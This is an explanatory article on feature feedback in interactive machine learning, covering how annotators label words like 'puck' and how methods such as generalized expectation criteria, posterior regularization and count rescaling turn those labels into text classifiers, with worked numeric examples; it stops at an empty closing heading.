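# Labeled features and feature feedback in interactive machine learning

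## What it means to label a feature

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into classes. A common test problem is to separate baseball posts from hockey posts, taken from two Usenet discussion groups. The usual way to train the program is to have a person read posts one at a time and mark each as baseball or hockey. But the person also knows that any post containing the word "puck" is very likely about hockey, which is information about many posts at once. In *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008), Druck, Mann and McCallum called this kind of knowledge a labeled feature, and they trained classifiers on labeled features without any labeled posts.

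A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model can use, such as the presence of a word in a text or of stripes in a picture. Feature feedback is any judgment a person makes about features, such as labeling the word "puck" as a sign of hockey. It is part of interactive machine learning, in which a person and a program take turns during training. The main practical question is whether a minute spent labeling words improves a classifier more than a minute spent labeling whole posts.

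### Word counts, weights and scores

Most of this research represents a document as a list of word counts. A post that reads "Leafs goalie lost the puck, and the puck went in" becomes a 2 for "the", a 2 for "puck", a 1 for each of its other words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. This discards word order. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, also counted adjacent pairs and triples of words, which keeps a little of the order. This gave them 33,378 features for one collection of news articles.

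A linear classifier attaches a weight to each feature, multiplies every count by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. A positive score means hockey and a negative score means baseball. If "puck" has a weight of 1.5, "goalie" has a weight of 1, and b and all the other weights are zero, the post about the goalie scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, so the classifier labels it as hockey. Training means finding good weights.

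Classifiers are normally trained on instance labels, each of which is a person's judgment about a whole example ("this post is about hockey"). Unlabeled posts are usually plentiful, but reading them takes time. Active learning tries to save some of that time by letting the program choose which post the person should label next. In the most common version, uncertainty sampling, the program chooses the post that the current model classifies with the least confidence. For a linear classifier, that is the post whose score is closest to the boundary at zero.

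Accuracy, the share of posts that the classifier gets right, is a fair measure for baseball against hockey because the two groups are about the same size. It is misleading when one class is rare. The 20 Newsgroups collection, which the sports posts come from, holds about 20,000 posts in 20 groups, so a program that always answers "not hockey" is right for 95% of them but finds no hockey posts. For such problems researchers use precision (P), the share of posts marked as hockey that are about hockey, and recall (R), the share of all hockey posts that the program finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If a collection holds 1,000 hockey posts and a classifier marks 800 posts as hockey, 600 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67.

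Precision and recall can also measure how well a person picks the useful words from a list. Precision is the share of the person's picks that are useful, and recall is the share of the useful words that the person picked. Raghavan and colleagues report these measures for people and F1 for classifiers, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Why a few labels leave the weights open

Suppose an annotator has labeled one hockey post and one baseball post. Much of this work uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. With only two posts, the weights are proportional to the difference between the two lists of word counts. If the hockey post contains "puck" twice and "Tuesday" twice, and the baseball post contains neither, both words get the same weight, because nothing in the two labels distinguishes them.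 More labels will eventually show that "Tuesday" is uninformative, since it will turn up in baseball posts too, but there are thousands of words like it.

*Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels* (Godbole, Harpale and colleagues, 2004) shows this effect in a support vector machine trained to recognize news articles in a class called "interest". With one labeled document per class, the words with the largest positive weights included "forecast", "bank", "noon" and "england". With 50 per class, "rate" had the largest weight, and "pct" (percent) and "interest" had joined the list. Most people asked to name words for this class would have offered "rate" and "interest" before reading any articles.

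Raghavan and colleagues tried using a statistical procedure to pick out the important words before training, and got tiny gains or none. They point out that choosing features well takes a lot of labeled data, but the reason to choose features is that labeled data is scarce.

A person who labels a feature can add evidence from outside the labeled set. One of the test problems used by Raghavan and colleagues was to find news stories about Hurricane Mitch in a collection that also covered Hurricane George. "Storm" occurs in 50% of the Mitch stories and 75% of the George stories, and "damage" in 27% and 54%, so both words help to find hurricane stories but do little to separate the two storms. "Mitch" occurs in 42% of the Mitch stories and none of the George stories, and a reader who knows the storms' names can pick it out at once. Feature labels may help even more when one class is rare. Small,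 Wallace and colleagues (2011), in *The Constrained Weight Space SVM*, worked with doctors who screen medical abstracts for a clinical question. A search can return many thousands of abstracts, of which only a few tens are relevant. A doctor can say directly that the word "humans" is a mild sign of relevance, while a classifier would need a substantial number of those few relevant abstracts to learn this. The paper describes instance labels as an often indirect form of supervision.

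People classify a post by understanding its sentences, whereas a linear classifier only adds up weighted word counts, so a word that matters to a reader may not help the classifier. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can name the words that do.

The problem also arises outside text classification. People train reward models, which score an AI system's behavior, by saying which of two answers they prefer. These judgments are also scarce, and a preference doesn't show whether the person chose the answer for its accuracy, tone or length.

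### Five kinds of judgment about features

The simplest question to ask an annotator about a word is whether it is relevant. Raghavan and colleagues showed participants one feature at a time and told them to mark it as relevant if it was more likely to occur in one class than in the other. "Puck" and "pitching" are both relevant to distinguishing baseball from hockey, while the instructions gave "banana" as an example of a word that is not relevant. The annotator does not have to say which class a word indicates. The program works that out from labeled posts, so a relevance judgment cannot train a classifier by itself.

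A person can also label a word with the class it indicates, such as "puck" with hockey. Every unlabeled post containing "puck" then becomes usable evidence. Druck and colleagues adjust the model until its average prediction over all such posts is close to a stated expectation, for instance 90% hockey. Their annotators could also discard a word. An annotator would probably discard "the", since it has no strong connection to either sport. With more classes, a word may deserve several labels. If the collection also held basketball posts, "shots" would fit both hockey and basketball.

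Some words indicate a class more strongly than others, and people can express this by ranking them. For film reviews, Small and colleagues let an expert rank words by how positive their weights should be, with "terrific" as the most positive, followed by "lively", "muddy" and "terrible". A hockey fan could similarly rank "nhl" above "shots". It is unclear how fine such distinctions can usefully be. Druck and colleagues considered asking people to state the class probabilities for each word, but decided against it because they doubted that people could estimate them accurately.

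Annotators highlight features while they label. They are already reading the post, so marking "puck" along with the label takes little extra time. However, the mark can be ambiguous. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, discuss a labeler who files a document under politics and highlights "filibuster". The word is a good sign of politics, but few documents contain it. The highlight may refer to that word alone, to the words that tend to occur near it, or to a whole topic. Similarly, a labeler who clicks on the breast of a bird in a photograph could mean the color, the body part or some larger region.

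In the last kind of judgment, the annotator compares two examples. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) develops a theory of learning from such comparisons, and *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) describes the exchange step by step. The program predicts a class for a new post and displays an earlier post of that class as its explanation. If the prediction is right, nothing more happens. If the program mistakes a hockey post for a baseball post, the annotator gives the correct class and names a feature that the new post has and the displayed one lacks, such as "puck". For pictures, the feature might be "stripes", which distinguishes a zebra from a horse. Dasgupta and Sabato suggest that this may be easier to do reliably than thinking up predictive words, especially when there are many classes, because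 the annotator has two concrete examples to compare.

Their formal version assumes that the examples fall into groups, each with a single label. The feature must be true of every example in the new post's group and false of every example in the other post's group. The word "Tuesday" may well appear in one post and not the other, but it would not qualify because it would not separate the two groups in this way.

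### Annotators and oracles

Many experiments on feature feedback use an oracle instead of human annotators. An oracle is a program that computes what a well-informed person might answer, which is possible because the researchers already have the true label of every document in a benchmark collection. Annotators are real people, so they may be ignorant, careless or mistaken.

The oracle of Druck and colleagues calculates the mutual information between each word and the class, which measures how much knowing whether the word is present reduces uncertainty about the label. It accepts a word if its mutual information exceeds a threshold. For two classes, the threshold is the average mutual information of the 200 most informative words. The oracle then labels each accepted word with the class in which it occurs most often, plus any other class in which it occurs at least half as often. Raghavan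 and colleagues rank all features by the same quantity, which they call information gain.

The two can disagree when a word is statistically predictive but a person does not recognize it. In the same news collection, "ct" strongly indicates that an article reports company earnings, because it abbreviates "cents". One participant in the study by Raghavan and colleagues marked it as not relevant or unknown and understood it only later, while reading the articles. Experiments with oracles therefore estimate how much feature feedback could help if people gave nearly ideal answers, and experiments with real annotators are needed to find out how much of that benefit remains.

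For baseball and hockey, at least, people can label a good number of words on their own. Druck and colleagues had three people review the same 100 candidate words. All three labeled the same nine words for baseball, including "braves", "cubs", "hitter" and "pitching", and the same seven for hockey: "flyers", "goal", "hockey", "leafs", "nhl", "period" and "shots". "Puck" is missing, either because the automatic clustering that proposed the candidates left it out or because at least one of the three people did not associate it with hockey.

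### From search queries to labeled words

The idea came from document retrieval, where a user's query is already a short list of important words. For *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems* (1990), Croft and Das asked 20 people, nearly all from computer science and engineering departments, to describe a topic on which they wanted articles from a computing journal. The participants underlined the important words in their own descriptions, rated each from 1 to 3 and added related terms. Searches that used the ratings and the related words had 30% higher precision among the first ten results than a standard search.

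The participants then marked which of the retrieved abstracts were relevant and which words in them were interesting. A follow-up search had a precision of 0.23 when it added every word from the relevant abstracts to the query, and 0.38 when it added only the words the participants had marked. The test covered only twenty queries, but later work on classifiers would make the same comparison between judging a whole document and judging the words in it.

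Two groups brought the idea to text classification in 2004. In *Text Classification by Labeling Words*, Liu, Li and colleagues wanted users to supply representative words for each class instead of labeling documents, but found that unaided users could think of only a few. Their system therefore clustered the unlabeled documents, ranked the words by how well they distinguished the clusters, and let the user choose from the top of the list. Two students and a researcher independently chose nearly the same words. Accuracy stopped improving or fell beyond about 20 words per class, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the later words being less representative.

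Godbole and colleagues built a program that let users assign classes to words as well as documents. Their example was a reader who links "wicket", "run", "stump" and "ball" to cricket and so avoids scanning long articles for those words. Raghavan and colleagues later pointed out that the tests of word labeling in that work relied on an oracle and showed little improvement over ordinary active learning.

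Work on active learning proper began in 2005, when Raghavan, Madani and Jones combined the two kinds of question in *InterActive Feature Selection*. In each round, their program presented one uncertain document to label and a list of words to judge. They also timed people as they labeled words and documents, and they extended the analysis in a longer article in 2006. Druck and colleagues used no labeled documents in their 2008 work, and Small and colleagues added rankings in 2011. When Poulis and Dasgupta surveyed the field in 2017, they found many experiments but little theoretical work. The proofs published since then deal largely with features that distinguish two examples, and *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) places the protocol for such feedback in a more general framework.

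## Training a classifier from labeled words: generalized expectation criteria

The usual training procedures need labeled posts, but an annotator who labels "puck" as hockey has labeled only a word. Nearly all the earlier methods that Druck and colleagues reviewed converted labeled words into labeled examples, for instance by marking posts that contain hockey words as hockey. Their own method leaves the posts unlabeled and trains the model to bring its average prediction for posts containing "puck" close to an expected value, such as 90% hockey.

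A generalized expectation (GE) criterion is a term in the training objective that scores how close the model's predictions come to a stated expectation. McCallum, Mann and Druck (2007), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria*, proposed it partly as a safer way for people to correct a model. A developer who keeps seeing the same mistake may want to change a weight by hand, but the weights depend on one another. Raising the weight of "puck" also raises the score of posts that were already classified correctly because they contain "goalie" and "nhl". People have better intuitions about the data than about the weights. In the 2007 note's example, an expert would expect at least 70% of documents containing "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball.

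### From scores to an average prediction

The method needs a classifier that outputs probabilities. Druck and colleagues used logistic regression, which converts the score of a linear classifier into a probability:

p(hockey) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2.2 gives 0.9, and the post about the goalie, which scored 4, gets 0.98. The score is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. For example, ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.2. With more than two classes, the model has a separate weight for each pair of word and class. It computes one score per class, and the probability of a class is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all classes.

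Suppose that four unlabeled posts contain "puck" and the current model gives them hockey probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the predicted class distribution for "puck" is 0.6 hockey and 0.4 baseball. Each post counts once, no matter how many times the word appears in it.

Training compares this with a reference distribution, the class probabilities expected among posts that contain the word. The annotator supplies only a label, so a rule sets the probabilities. The classes the annotator named share 0.9 equally, and the remaining classes share 0.1. For "puck" this gives 0.9 for hockey and 0.1 for baseball. If basketball were a third class and the annotator had labeled "shots" with both hockey and basketball, each would get 0.45 and baseball 0.1. In the full 20 Newsgroups collection, a word labeled with one newsgroup gets 0.9 for that group and about 0.005 for each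 of the other 19.

Druck and colleagues tried a second rule, in which the labeled words in each post vote on its class. A post with "puck", "nhl" and "pitching" would count as two-thirds hockey. The reference distribution for "puck" is the average of these votes over the posts that contain it.

### The penalty for one labeled word

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from the reference. If r is the reference distribution and q is the predicted one, it is the sum over classes of r ln(r/q). For "puck" this is

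0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

An untrained model, whose weights are all zero, predicts 0.5 and has a penalty of 0.37. The penalty drops to 0.04 at a prediction of 0.8 and to zero at 0.9. It then rises to 0.14 at 0.99, so the objective also penalizes predictions more confident than the reference. This is a small disadvantage for a word like "nhl", which may be an almost certain sign of hockey. The general definition of a GE criterion allows other scoring functions, including a one-sided penalty that would fit the "70% or more" in the statement about "ice".

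The reference distribution applies to the model's average prediction over the posts that contain a word. If ten posts contain "puck", a model that gives nine of them a hockey probability near 1 and the tenth a probability near 0 matches the reference as well as a model that gives all ten 0.9. The model can therefore still label an occasional baseball post that mentions a puck as baseball.

The full objective adds up the penalties for all labeled words and then adds a cost for large weights. Training minimizes

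Σₖ D(rₖ ‖ qₖ) + Σⱼ wⱼ² / 2σ²

where k runs over the labeled words, D is the KL divergence, j runs over all the weights, and σ² is 1. The second sum comes from a Gaussian prior, an assumption made before training that weights are probably close to zero. Posts without any labeled word do not appear in the first sum at all. If labeled posts are available, their usual training term can simply join the objective.

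### How unlabeled words gain weight

Twenty labeled words cannot determine thousands of weights, and many different settings would match the reference distributions equally well. The prior decides among them. Suppose "puck" and "goal" always occur together, once each, and between them must supply log-odds of 2.2. If "puck" has the whole weight, the prior adds 2.2²/2, or about 2.4. If each word has a weight of 1.1, it adds 2 × 1.1²/2, or about 1.2. Because the cost depends on the square of a weight, two moderate weights are cheaper than one large one. "Goal" therefore gains weight even though nobody labeled it, and it can then help to classify posts that don't mention a puck. (Separate weights for the two classes, as in the version by Druck and colleagues, would halve both figures.)

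In this small example, the prior would keep the model from reaching 0.9, because the prior's penalty is larger in both cases than the 0.37 penalty that reaching 0.9 would remove. If n words always occur together, once each, the best compromise is the total score s at which p(hockey) + s/n = 0.9. The prediction is then 0.58 with one word, 0.63 with two, 0.78 with ten and 0.88 with a hundred. Spreading the weight over many words therefore lets the model come close to its reference distributions. The classifier only needs to give the right class a probability above 0.5, so it can be accurate even when its probabilities are too close to 0.5.

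The gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves each weight, shows which words benefit. With two classes, the penalty for "puck" pushes the weight of word j toward hockey by

(r − q) / (q(1 − q)) × the average of p(1 − p)xⱼ over the posts containing "puck"

Here r and q are the reference and predicted shares of hockey, p is the predicted probability for a single post, and xⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in that post. When the model gives every "puck" post the same probability, the expression reduces to (r − q) times the average count of word j. If r is 0.9 and q is 0.6, a word that averages 0.4 occurrences per "puck" post, as "goal" might, gets a push of 0.12, while "shortstop", with an average of 0.01, gets 0.003.

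By the same formula, "the", which appears perhaps eight times per post, gets a push of 2.4 toward hockey. The baseball labels keep the classifier from treating it as a hockey word. If the annotator has labeled "pitching" with baseball and "the" is just as common in posts about pitching, the two pushes cancel. An annotator therefore has to label words for both classes. If "puck" were the only labeled word, no weight would ever be negative, and the classifier would never assign a post to baseball.

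*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) showed that the gradient is proportional to a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In a post that contains "puck", the unknown label is treated as random, with the probability p that the model gives to hockey. The first quantity is what word j contributes to the hockey score, which is xⱼ if the label is hockey and 0 if it is not. The second is what the post contributes to the count of hockey posts containing "puck", which is 1 or 0. Their covariance is p(1 − p)xⱼ. In a post without "puck", the second quantity is always 0, so the covariance is also 0. The gradient is the average of these covariances over the unlabeled posts, multiplied by the factor in front.

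A word therefore gains weight from "puck" only through posts that contain both words. Posts on which the model is undecided matter most, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. The 2009 paper describes GE as a form of bootstrapping because GE uses a small amount of supervision to learn about related features.

### Sequences and the cost of training

Many language tasks require a label for each word instead of one for the whole document. *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning of Conditional Random Fields* (Mann and McCallum, 2008) applies GE to apartment advertisements in which every word belongs to one of 11 fields, such as rent, size or contact. The model, a conditional random field, is the counterpart of logistic regression for sequences. It assigns a probability to a whole sequence of labels, and its weights can depend on two neighboring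 labels. An annotator might label "call" with contact and "bedroom" with size. The reference distribution for a word covers all its occurrences, which can have different labels. "Address" usually belongs to the address field, but in a request to "include the address of this rental" it belongs to contact.

The covariance is harder to compute here because it involves two neighboring labels at one place in the advertisement and the label of the constrained word, which may be anywhere else. Ordinary training takes time proportional to ns² for a text of n words and s possible labels. Mann and McCallum's algorithm makes one such pass for each label, which raises the time to ns³, or 11 times as much for the apartment advertisements. Druck and colleagues noticed in 2009 that labels with a reference probability of exactly zero need no pass. They divided all the probability among the labels that the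 annotator had named, usually one to four, and found no significant loss of accuracy. Even so, retraining between rounds of questions took 4 minutes on average for the apartment advertisements and 6 for a set of bibliographic references, which is a long wait in an interactive system. Their comparison method, trained on labeled sequences, took 3 and 5 minutes.

In document classification, an additional labeled word adds little computation. The classifier computes each post's probability once, and the new term in the objective needs only one more average over the posts that contain the word. Running time becomes a serious problem when constraints involve several labels at a time. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) estimate in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* that if constraints link labels in the same way as the model does, computing the GE gradient usually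 squares the running time.

Training is also not guaranteed to find the best weights. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, show that GE criteria are not convex, so a solution may be better than everything near it and still not be the best one. For example, ten posts contain "puck" once each, one of them also contains "Tuesday", and another contains "Friday". With a weight of 5 on "puck" and −20 on "Tuesday", nine posts are almost certainly hockey and one is baseball. The average probability of hockey is 0.89, and the penalty is practically zero. Putting the −20 on "Friday" instead works equally well. Halfway between these two settings, with −10 on each day, both posts become baseball, the average falls to 0.80 and the penalty rises to 0.04. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.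 The prior penalizes such extreme weights, but it does not remove the problem in general.

The starting weights can therefore affect the result. Mann and McCallum generally started from zero, though for sequences they got higher accuracy by starting from a simpler GE model that classifies each word separately. They also found a degenerate solution when the constraint was the overall share of each class. If the target shares were 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the model could predict exactly those three probabilities for every example, which satisfies the constraint but assigns every example to the first class. For problems with more than two classes, they prevented this by multiplying the scores by ten before converting them into probabilities, which pushes each prediction toward a single class. A word with two labels, like "shots", carries a similar risk, because the model could match the word's reference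 distribution by giving hockey and basketball equal probability in every post that contains it.

### Other methods that use the same kind of statement

GE applies the constraint directly to the model's average prediction. Three related methods apply it elsewhere, which changes how much computation training takes and how they handle overlapping statements.

Posterior regularization, developed by Ganchev and colleagues, applies the constraint to a second set of probabilities, separate from the model's own. Training alternates between two steps. The first finds the probabilities closest to the model's that satisfy the constraint. For the four posts at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, this adds the same amount, about 2.1, to the log-odds of each, which gives 0.99, 0.95, 0.89 and 0.77, with an average of 0.9. The second step trains the model on these probabilities as if they were labels. Neither step needs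 the covariance, so when a constraint splits into the same parts as the model, the model's ordinary algorithms are enough. However, the model may not satisfy the constraint when training ends. Where it makes sense, a user can repeat the first step on new examples and predict from the adjusted probabilities.

*Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) puts the constraint on the labels themselves. As Ganchev and colleagues describe it, the algorithm looks for the single labeling with high probability under the model and few constraint violations, then retrains the model on it. Given ten "puck" posts and a strong enough penalty, it would label nine as hockey and leave the one that looks least like hockey as baseball. A variant keeps the several best labelings instead of one. The method amounts to posterior regularization with definite labels instead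 of probabilities, so retraining doesn't reflect how uncertain each label was.

Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, treat an annotator's statement as an imprecise measurement of the unobserved true labels. For example, an annotator might state that 900 of the 1,000 posts containing "puck" are about hockey, give or take 50. A label on a single post is also a measurement, so labels on posts and on words enter the model in the same form. Exact calculation is intractable for nearly all kinds of measurement error, and Liang and colleagues' approximations lead to the same objective as posterior regularization. Ganchev and colleagues show that GE is a different approximation to the same model, one that replaces the unknown true number of hockey posts with the expected number.

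Liang and colleagues object to GE partly because of the covariance and partly because it does not handle redundant statements coherently. Suppose an annotator labels both "puck" and "goalie" with hockey, and the two words occur in exactly the same posts. The second label adds no information about those posts, but GE adds a second, identical penalty. In the earlier example with ten words that always occur together, this would raise the prediction from 0.78 to 0.82. In posterior regularization with strict constraints, probabilities that satisfy the first statement already satisfy the second, so nothing changes. The effect here is modest, but people tend to list near-synonyms, and a class with many of them would influence the predictions more than a class with few.

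The published results do not establish which method is better. On the apartment advertisements, GE was more accurate with 10 labeled advertisements (74.6% against 71.4%), and the measurement method was more accurate with 100 (82.5% against 80.5%). However, the two experiments used different features and different amounts of unlabeled text.

### How precise the reference distributions need to be

Although nobody measured the figure of 0.9, Druck and colleagues concluded that precise reference distributions did not seem necessary, because the same rule worked well on nine classification problems whose labeled words must have varied in strength. The prior may explain why. In the example with ten co-occurring words, reference values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 lead to predictions of 0.71, 0.78 and 0.83, which all put the posts in the same class.

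In 2010, Mann and McCallum directly tested how errors in the supplied estimates affect accuracy, though they used overall class shares instead of labeled words. When the task was finding names in news text, the most common class made up 84% of the examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when they told the model that this class's share was 61%, but much further when they gave all nine classes nearly equal shares. Better estimates mattered more in a second task with 44 parts of speech.

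Their earlier work on apartment advertisements is more relevant to labeled words, and it shows that more precise estimates of how often a word has each label can improve accuracy. With 33 labeled words and a rule that gave 0.99 to the most common label, Mann and McCallum reached an accuracy of 68.3%. When they instead counted how often each word had each label in annotated text, accuracy rose to 73.0%. Counting takes annotation work, and the same amount of work helped more when it covered more words. About 1,000 annotated occurrences gave 72% accuracy when they covered 33 words and nearly 76% when they covered 99. Annotating only one occurrence per word gave much lower accuracy than the 0.99 rule, since that occurrence might show an unusual use of the word.

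A rough value can do real damage when it is on the wrong side of one half, which can easily happen with a rare class. The doctors who screened medical abstracts regarded "humans" as a mild sign of relevance. Suppose 50 of 5,000 abstracts are relevant, and the word occurs in 40 of these and in 2,000 of the others. The doctors are right, because the word is twice as common in relevant abstracts (80% against 40%). Yet only 2% of the abstracts that contain it are relevant. A reference of 0.9 would push the model toward accepting more than 2,000 abstracts to find 40. The doctors are comparing how often the word occurs in the two classes, whereas a reference distribution also depends on how common each class is. For rare classes, someone has to convert the doctors' judgment into a reference distribution before the label is usable.

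### When co-occurrence is misleading

GE assumes that words which occur alongside a labeled word tend to belong to the same class. Unlike some other methods that learn from unlabeled data, it does not need to assume that few examples lie near the boundary between the classes. To test how much co-occurrence contributes, Druck and colleagues trained a version in which only the labeled words could have weights. Allowing the other words to have weights gave a higher F1 on eight of nine data sets, whether an oracle or automatic clustering chose the candidate words. So co-occurrence was usually a good guide to class in these collections.

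It can still go wrong when every label is correct. Suppose an annotator has labeled "puck" with hockey and "pitching" with baseball, and each word occurs in 200 posts, all of the right class. One hockey fan signs every message with "Pittsburgh", so that word appears in 60 of the "puck" posts but in only 4 of the "pitching" posts. Another 100 posts mention Pittsburgh while discussing its baseball team, the Pirates, and use neither labeled word. Across the collection, "Pittsburgh" is a sign of baseball, since 104 of the 164 posts that contain it are about that sport.

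Training starts with all weights at zero and every prediction at 0.5, so the gap to the reference is 0.4 for both labeled words. The average count of "Pittsburgh" is 0.30 in "puck" posts and 0.02 in "pitching" posts. Training therefore pushes its weight toward hockey by 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 and toward baseball by 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. The word becomes evidence for hockey, and the classifier begins to shift its predictions for the posts about the Pirates toward hockey. Those 100 posts cannot correct the mistake because they contain no labeled word and the objective leaves them out. An oracle that labeled the same two words would cause the same error, and no change to the reference value of 0.9 would reverse it as long as both words used the same value.

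The annotator can fix this by also labeling "pirates" with baseball. If that word occurs in exactly those 100 posts, "Pittsburgh" gets a further push of 0.4 toward baseball, which outweighs the effect of the signatures. But the annotator first has to notice the problem, and a list of candidate words does not show which posts the labels don't cover.

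## Other ways to build a feature judgment into a model

Generalized expectation training needs a class for every labeled word and a pool of unlabeled posts, and it can take minutes to run. Researchers have also tried simpler ways to make a classifier use the judgment that "puck" matters: increasing the word's counts, making training posts out of it, adding imagined occurrences of it to a probability model, and constraining its weight. These methods assume different things about what the annotator knows, and a mistaken label does more damage in some than in others.

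### Rescaling word counts

Raghavan and colleagues multiply by 10 the counts of every word the annotator marks as relevant, leave the other counts alone, and train a support vector machine as usual. The annotator only has to judge whether a word is relevant, since the labeled posts determine which class it indicates.

Their illustration has two words and two posts. The post labeled +1 has the counts (1, 2), and the post labeled −1 has the counts (2, 1). The boundary with the widest gap has the weights (−1, 1), so the two words matter equally. Suppose the annotator marks the first word as relevant. Its counts become 10 and 20, and the new weights are (−0.198, 0.0198). Since the classifier also multiplies this word's count by 10 in every future post, the weights on the original counts are −1.98 and 0.0198, a ratio of 100 to 1. The factor of 10 enters twice, once because the enlarged counts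 attract a larger weight and once because that weight then multiplies an enlarged count. (The article prints different weights, and the signs of its second pair are reversed.)

Poulis and Dasgupta reach the same classifier by another route. Like the GE objective, a support vector machine penalizes the squares of its weights, which is known as regularization. Poulis and Dasgupta leave the counts unchanged and weaken the penalty for marked words:

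A₁w₁² + A₂w₂² + …

Here Aⱼ is 1 for an unmarked word and less than 1 for a marked one. They prove that training with this penalty is equivalent to multiplying each count by 1/√Aⱼ and using the ordinary penalty. If uⱼ = √Aⱼ wⱼ, the penalty becomes the unweighted sum of the uⱼ², and each term wⱼxⱼ of the score becomes uⱼ(xⱼ/√Aⱼ), so the two problems differ only in notation.

Multiplying by 10 therefore means setting Aⱼ to 1/100. In the two-word example, the ordinary penalty is 2 for the weights (−1, 1) and 3.92 for (−1.98, 0.0198), so training prefers the equal weights. With A₁ at 1/100, the penalties are 1.01 and 0.04, so training prefers the unequal weights. Marking a word makes the standard deviation of its weight under the Gaussian prior ten times as large, so the annotator is in effect saying that a large weight on this word, positive or negative, would be unsurprising. Poulis and Dasgupta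 used a milder setting of 1/20 in their experiments, which corresponds to multiplying the counts by about 4.5.

Multiplying the unmarked counts by 0 instead of 1 would have deleted those words. Raghavan and colleagues kept them because they expected people to miss some useful words. Marking a useless word is a serious mistake when there are few labeled posts. If "puck" and "Tuesday" both separate the only two labeled posts, an annotator who marks only "Tuesday" gives it 100 times the weight of "puck". Further labels correct this once "Tuesday" has appeared in both classes.

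Rescaling doesn't help the words that occur alongside a marked word. Poulis and Dasgupta consider this a drawback for rare words such as "filibuster".

### Turning labeled words into training posts

A labeled word can also enter training as a post of its own. Godbole and colleagues had used artificial documents consisting of a single word, and Raghavan and Allan (2007), in *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*, added a way to control their influence. The artificial hockey post has the value r for "puck" and 0 for every other word. A support vector machine tries to give each hockey post a score of at least 1 and pays a cost when it falls short, so the artificial post adds the condition

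r × w(puck) + b ≥ 1

If b is 0, this sets a minimum weight of 1 when r is 1 and 0.1 when r is 10, the value that Raghavan and Allan used. A larger r therefore weakens the effect of the annotator's label. Unlike rescaling, this method requires the annotator to name a class. It also acts directly on only one weight.

Labeled words have a wider effect when they supply labels for real posts. McCallum and Nigam (1999) matched unlabeled documents against a few keywords per class and used the resulting approximate labels to start training. Liu and colleagues instead treated the labeled words for a class as one short document and compared every unlabeled post with it by cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of the two documents' counts for each word, divided by the lengths of both lists of counts, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Suppose the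 hockey words are "puck", "goalie", "leafs" and "nhl". The post "Leafs goalie lost the puck, and the puck went in" has a similarity of 4/(2 × 3.74), or 0.53, to the hockey words and 0 to a list of baseball words, so it is labeled as hockey.

For each class, Liu and colleagues assign a probability of 1 to a chosen percentage of the most similar posts. A less similar post's probability is its similarity divided by the lowest similarity in that group. If the lowest is 0.4, a post with a similarity of 0.2 gets a probability of 0.5 for hockey, and the other classes share the remaining 0.5. A post that contains no labeled word gets no label at first. Liu and colleagues use these labels to train naive Bayes, a classifier based on how often each word occurs in each class. They also tried expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between using the current classifier to estimate the missing labels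 and retraining it on those estimates.

On three of four data sets, the resulting classifier was only 2–3% less accurate than naive Bayes trained on the true labels of all the training documents, and on the fourth it was about 5% less accurate. Liu and colleagues also tried assigning each test document directly to the class with the most similar word list, which was far less accurate. Both methods used the same labeled words, so most of the gain must have come from other words that the classifier learned from the matched documents. EM added little and slightly reduced accuracy on the computing newsgroups, which had similar classes and the least reliable representative words.

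Poulis and Dasgupta use a similar procedure so that a highlighted word such as "filibuster" helps label more documents. They first divide the vocabulary into topics, groups of words that tend to occur together, and connect each highlighted word to the topics it fits in the document where it was highlighted. Once the highlights tie a topic to a class, the program labels every unlabeled document it can classify with at least 75% confidence and adds these documents to the training set.

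Raghavan and Allan adapted the idea to support vector machines, following earlier work by Wu and Srihari (2004). Their method adds an unlabeled post to the training set as a hockey post, but multiplies the penalty for misclassifying it by its similarity to the hockey words. The penalty for misclassifying the post about the goalie would be 0.53 times the penalty for a post that a person had labeled. A post with several hockey words gets a larger multiplier, so near-synonyms help here by making the labels of individual posts more certain.

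They also compared the methods with one another, using an oracle and 12 labeled news articles per problem. F1 was 0.420 without feature feedback, 0.433 with one-word documents, 0.553 with rescaling, 0.592 with soft labels on unlabeled documents, and 0.651 with all three. Rescaling and soft labels together reached 0.638, so they seem to help in different ways, while one-word documents added almost nothing. Part of the gain over 0.420 is possible without feature feedback. All the systems, including the baseline, asked about a mixture of uncertain and top-ranked articles, and asking only about uncertain ones raised the baseline to 0.516. Raghavan and Allan had also tuned their settings for the combined system on some of these topics, which may have put the separate methods at a disadvantage.

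### A hand-written rule as extra data

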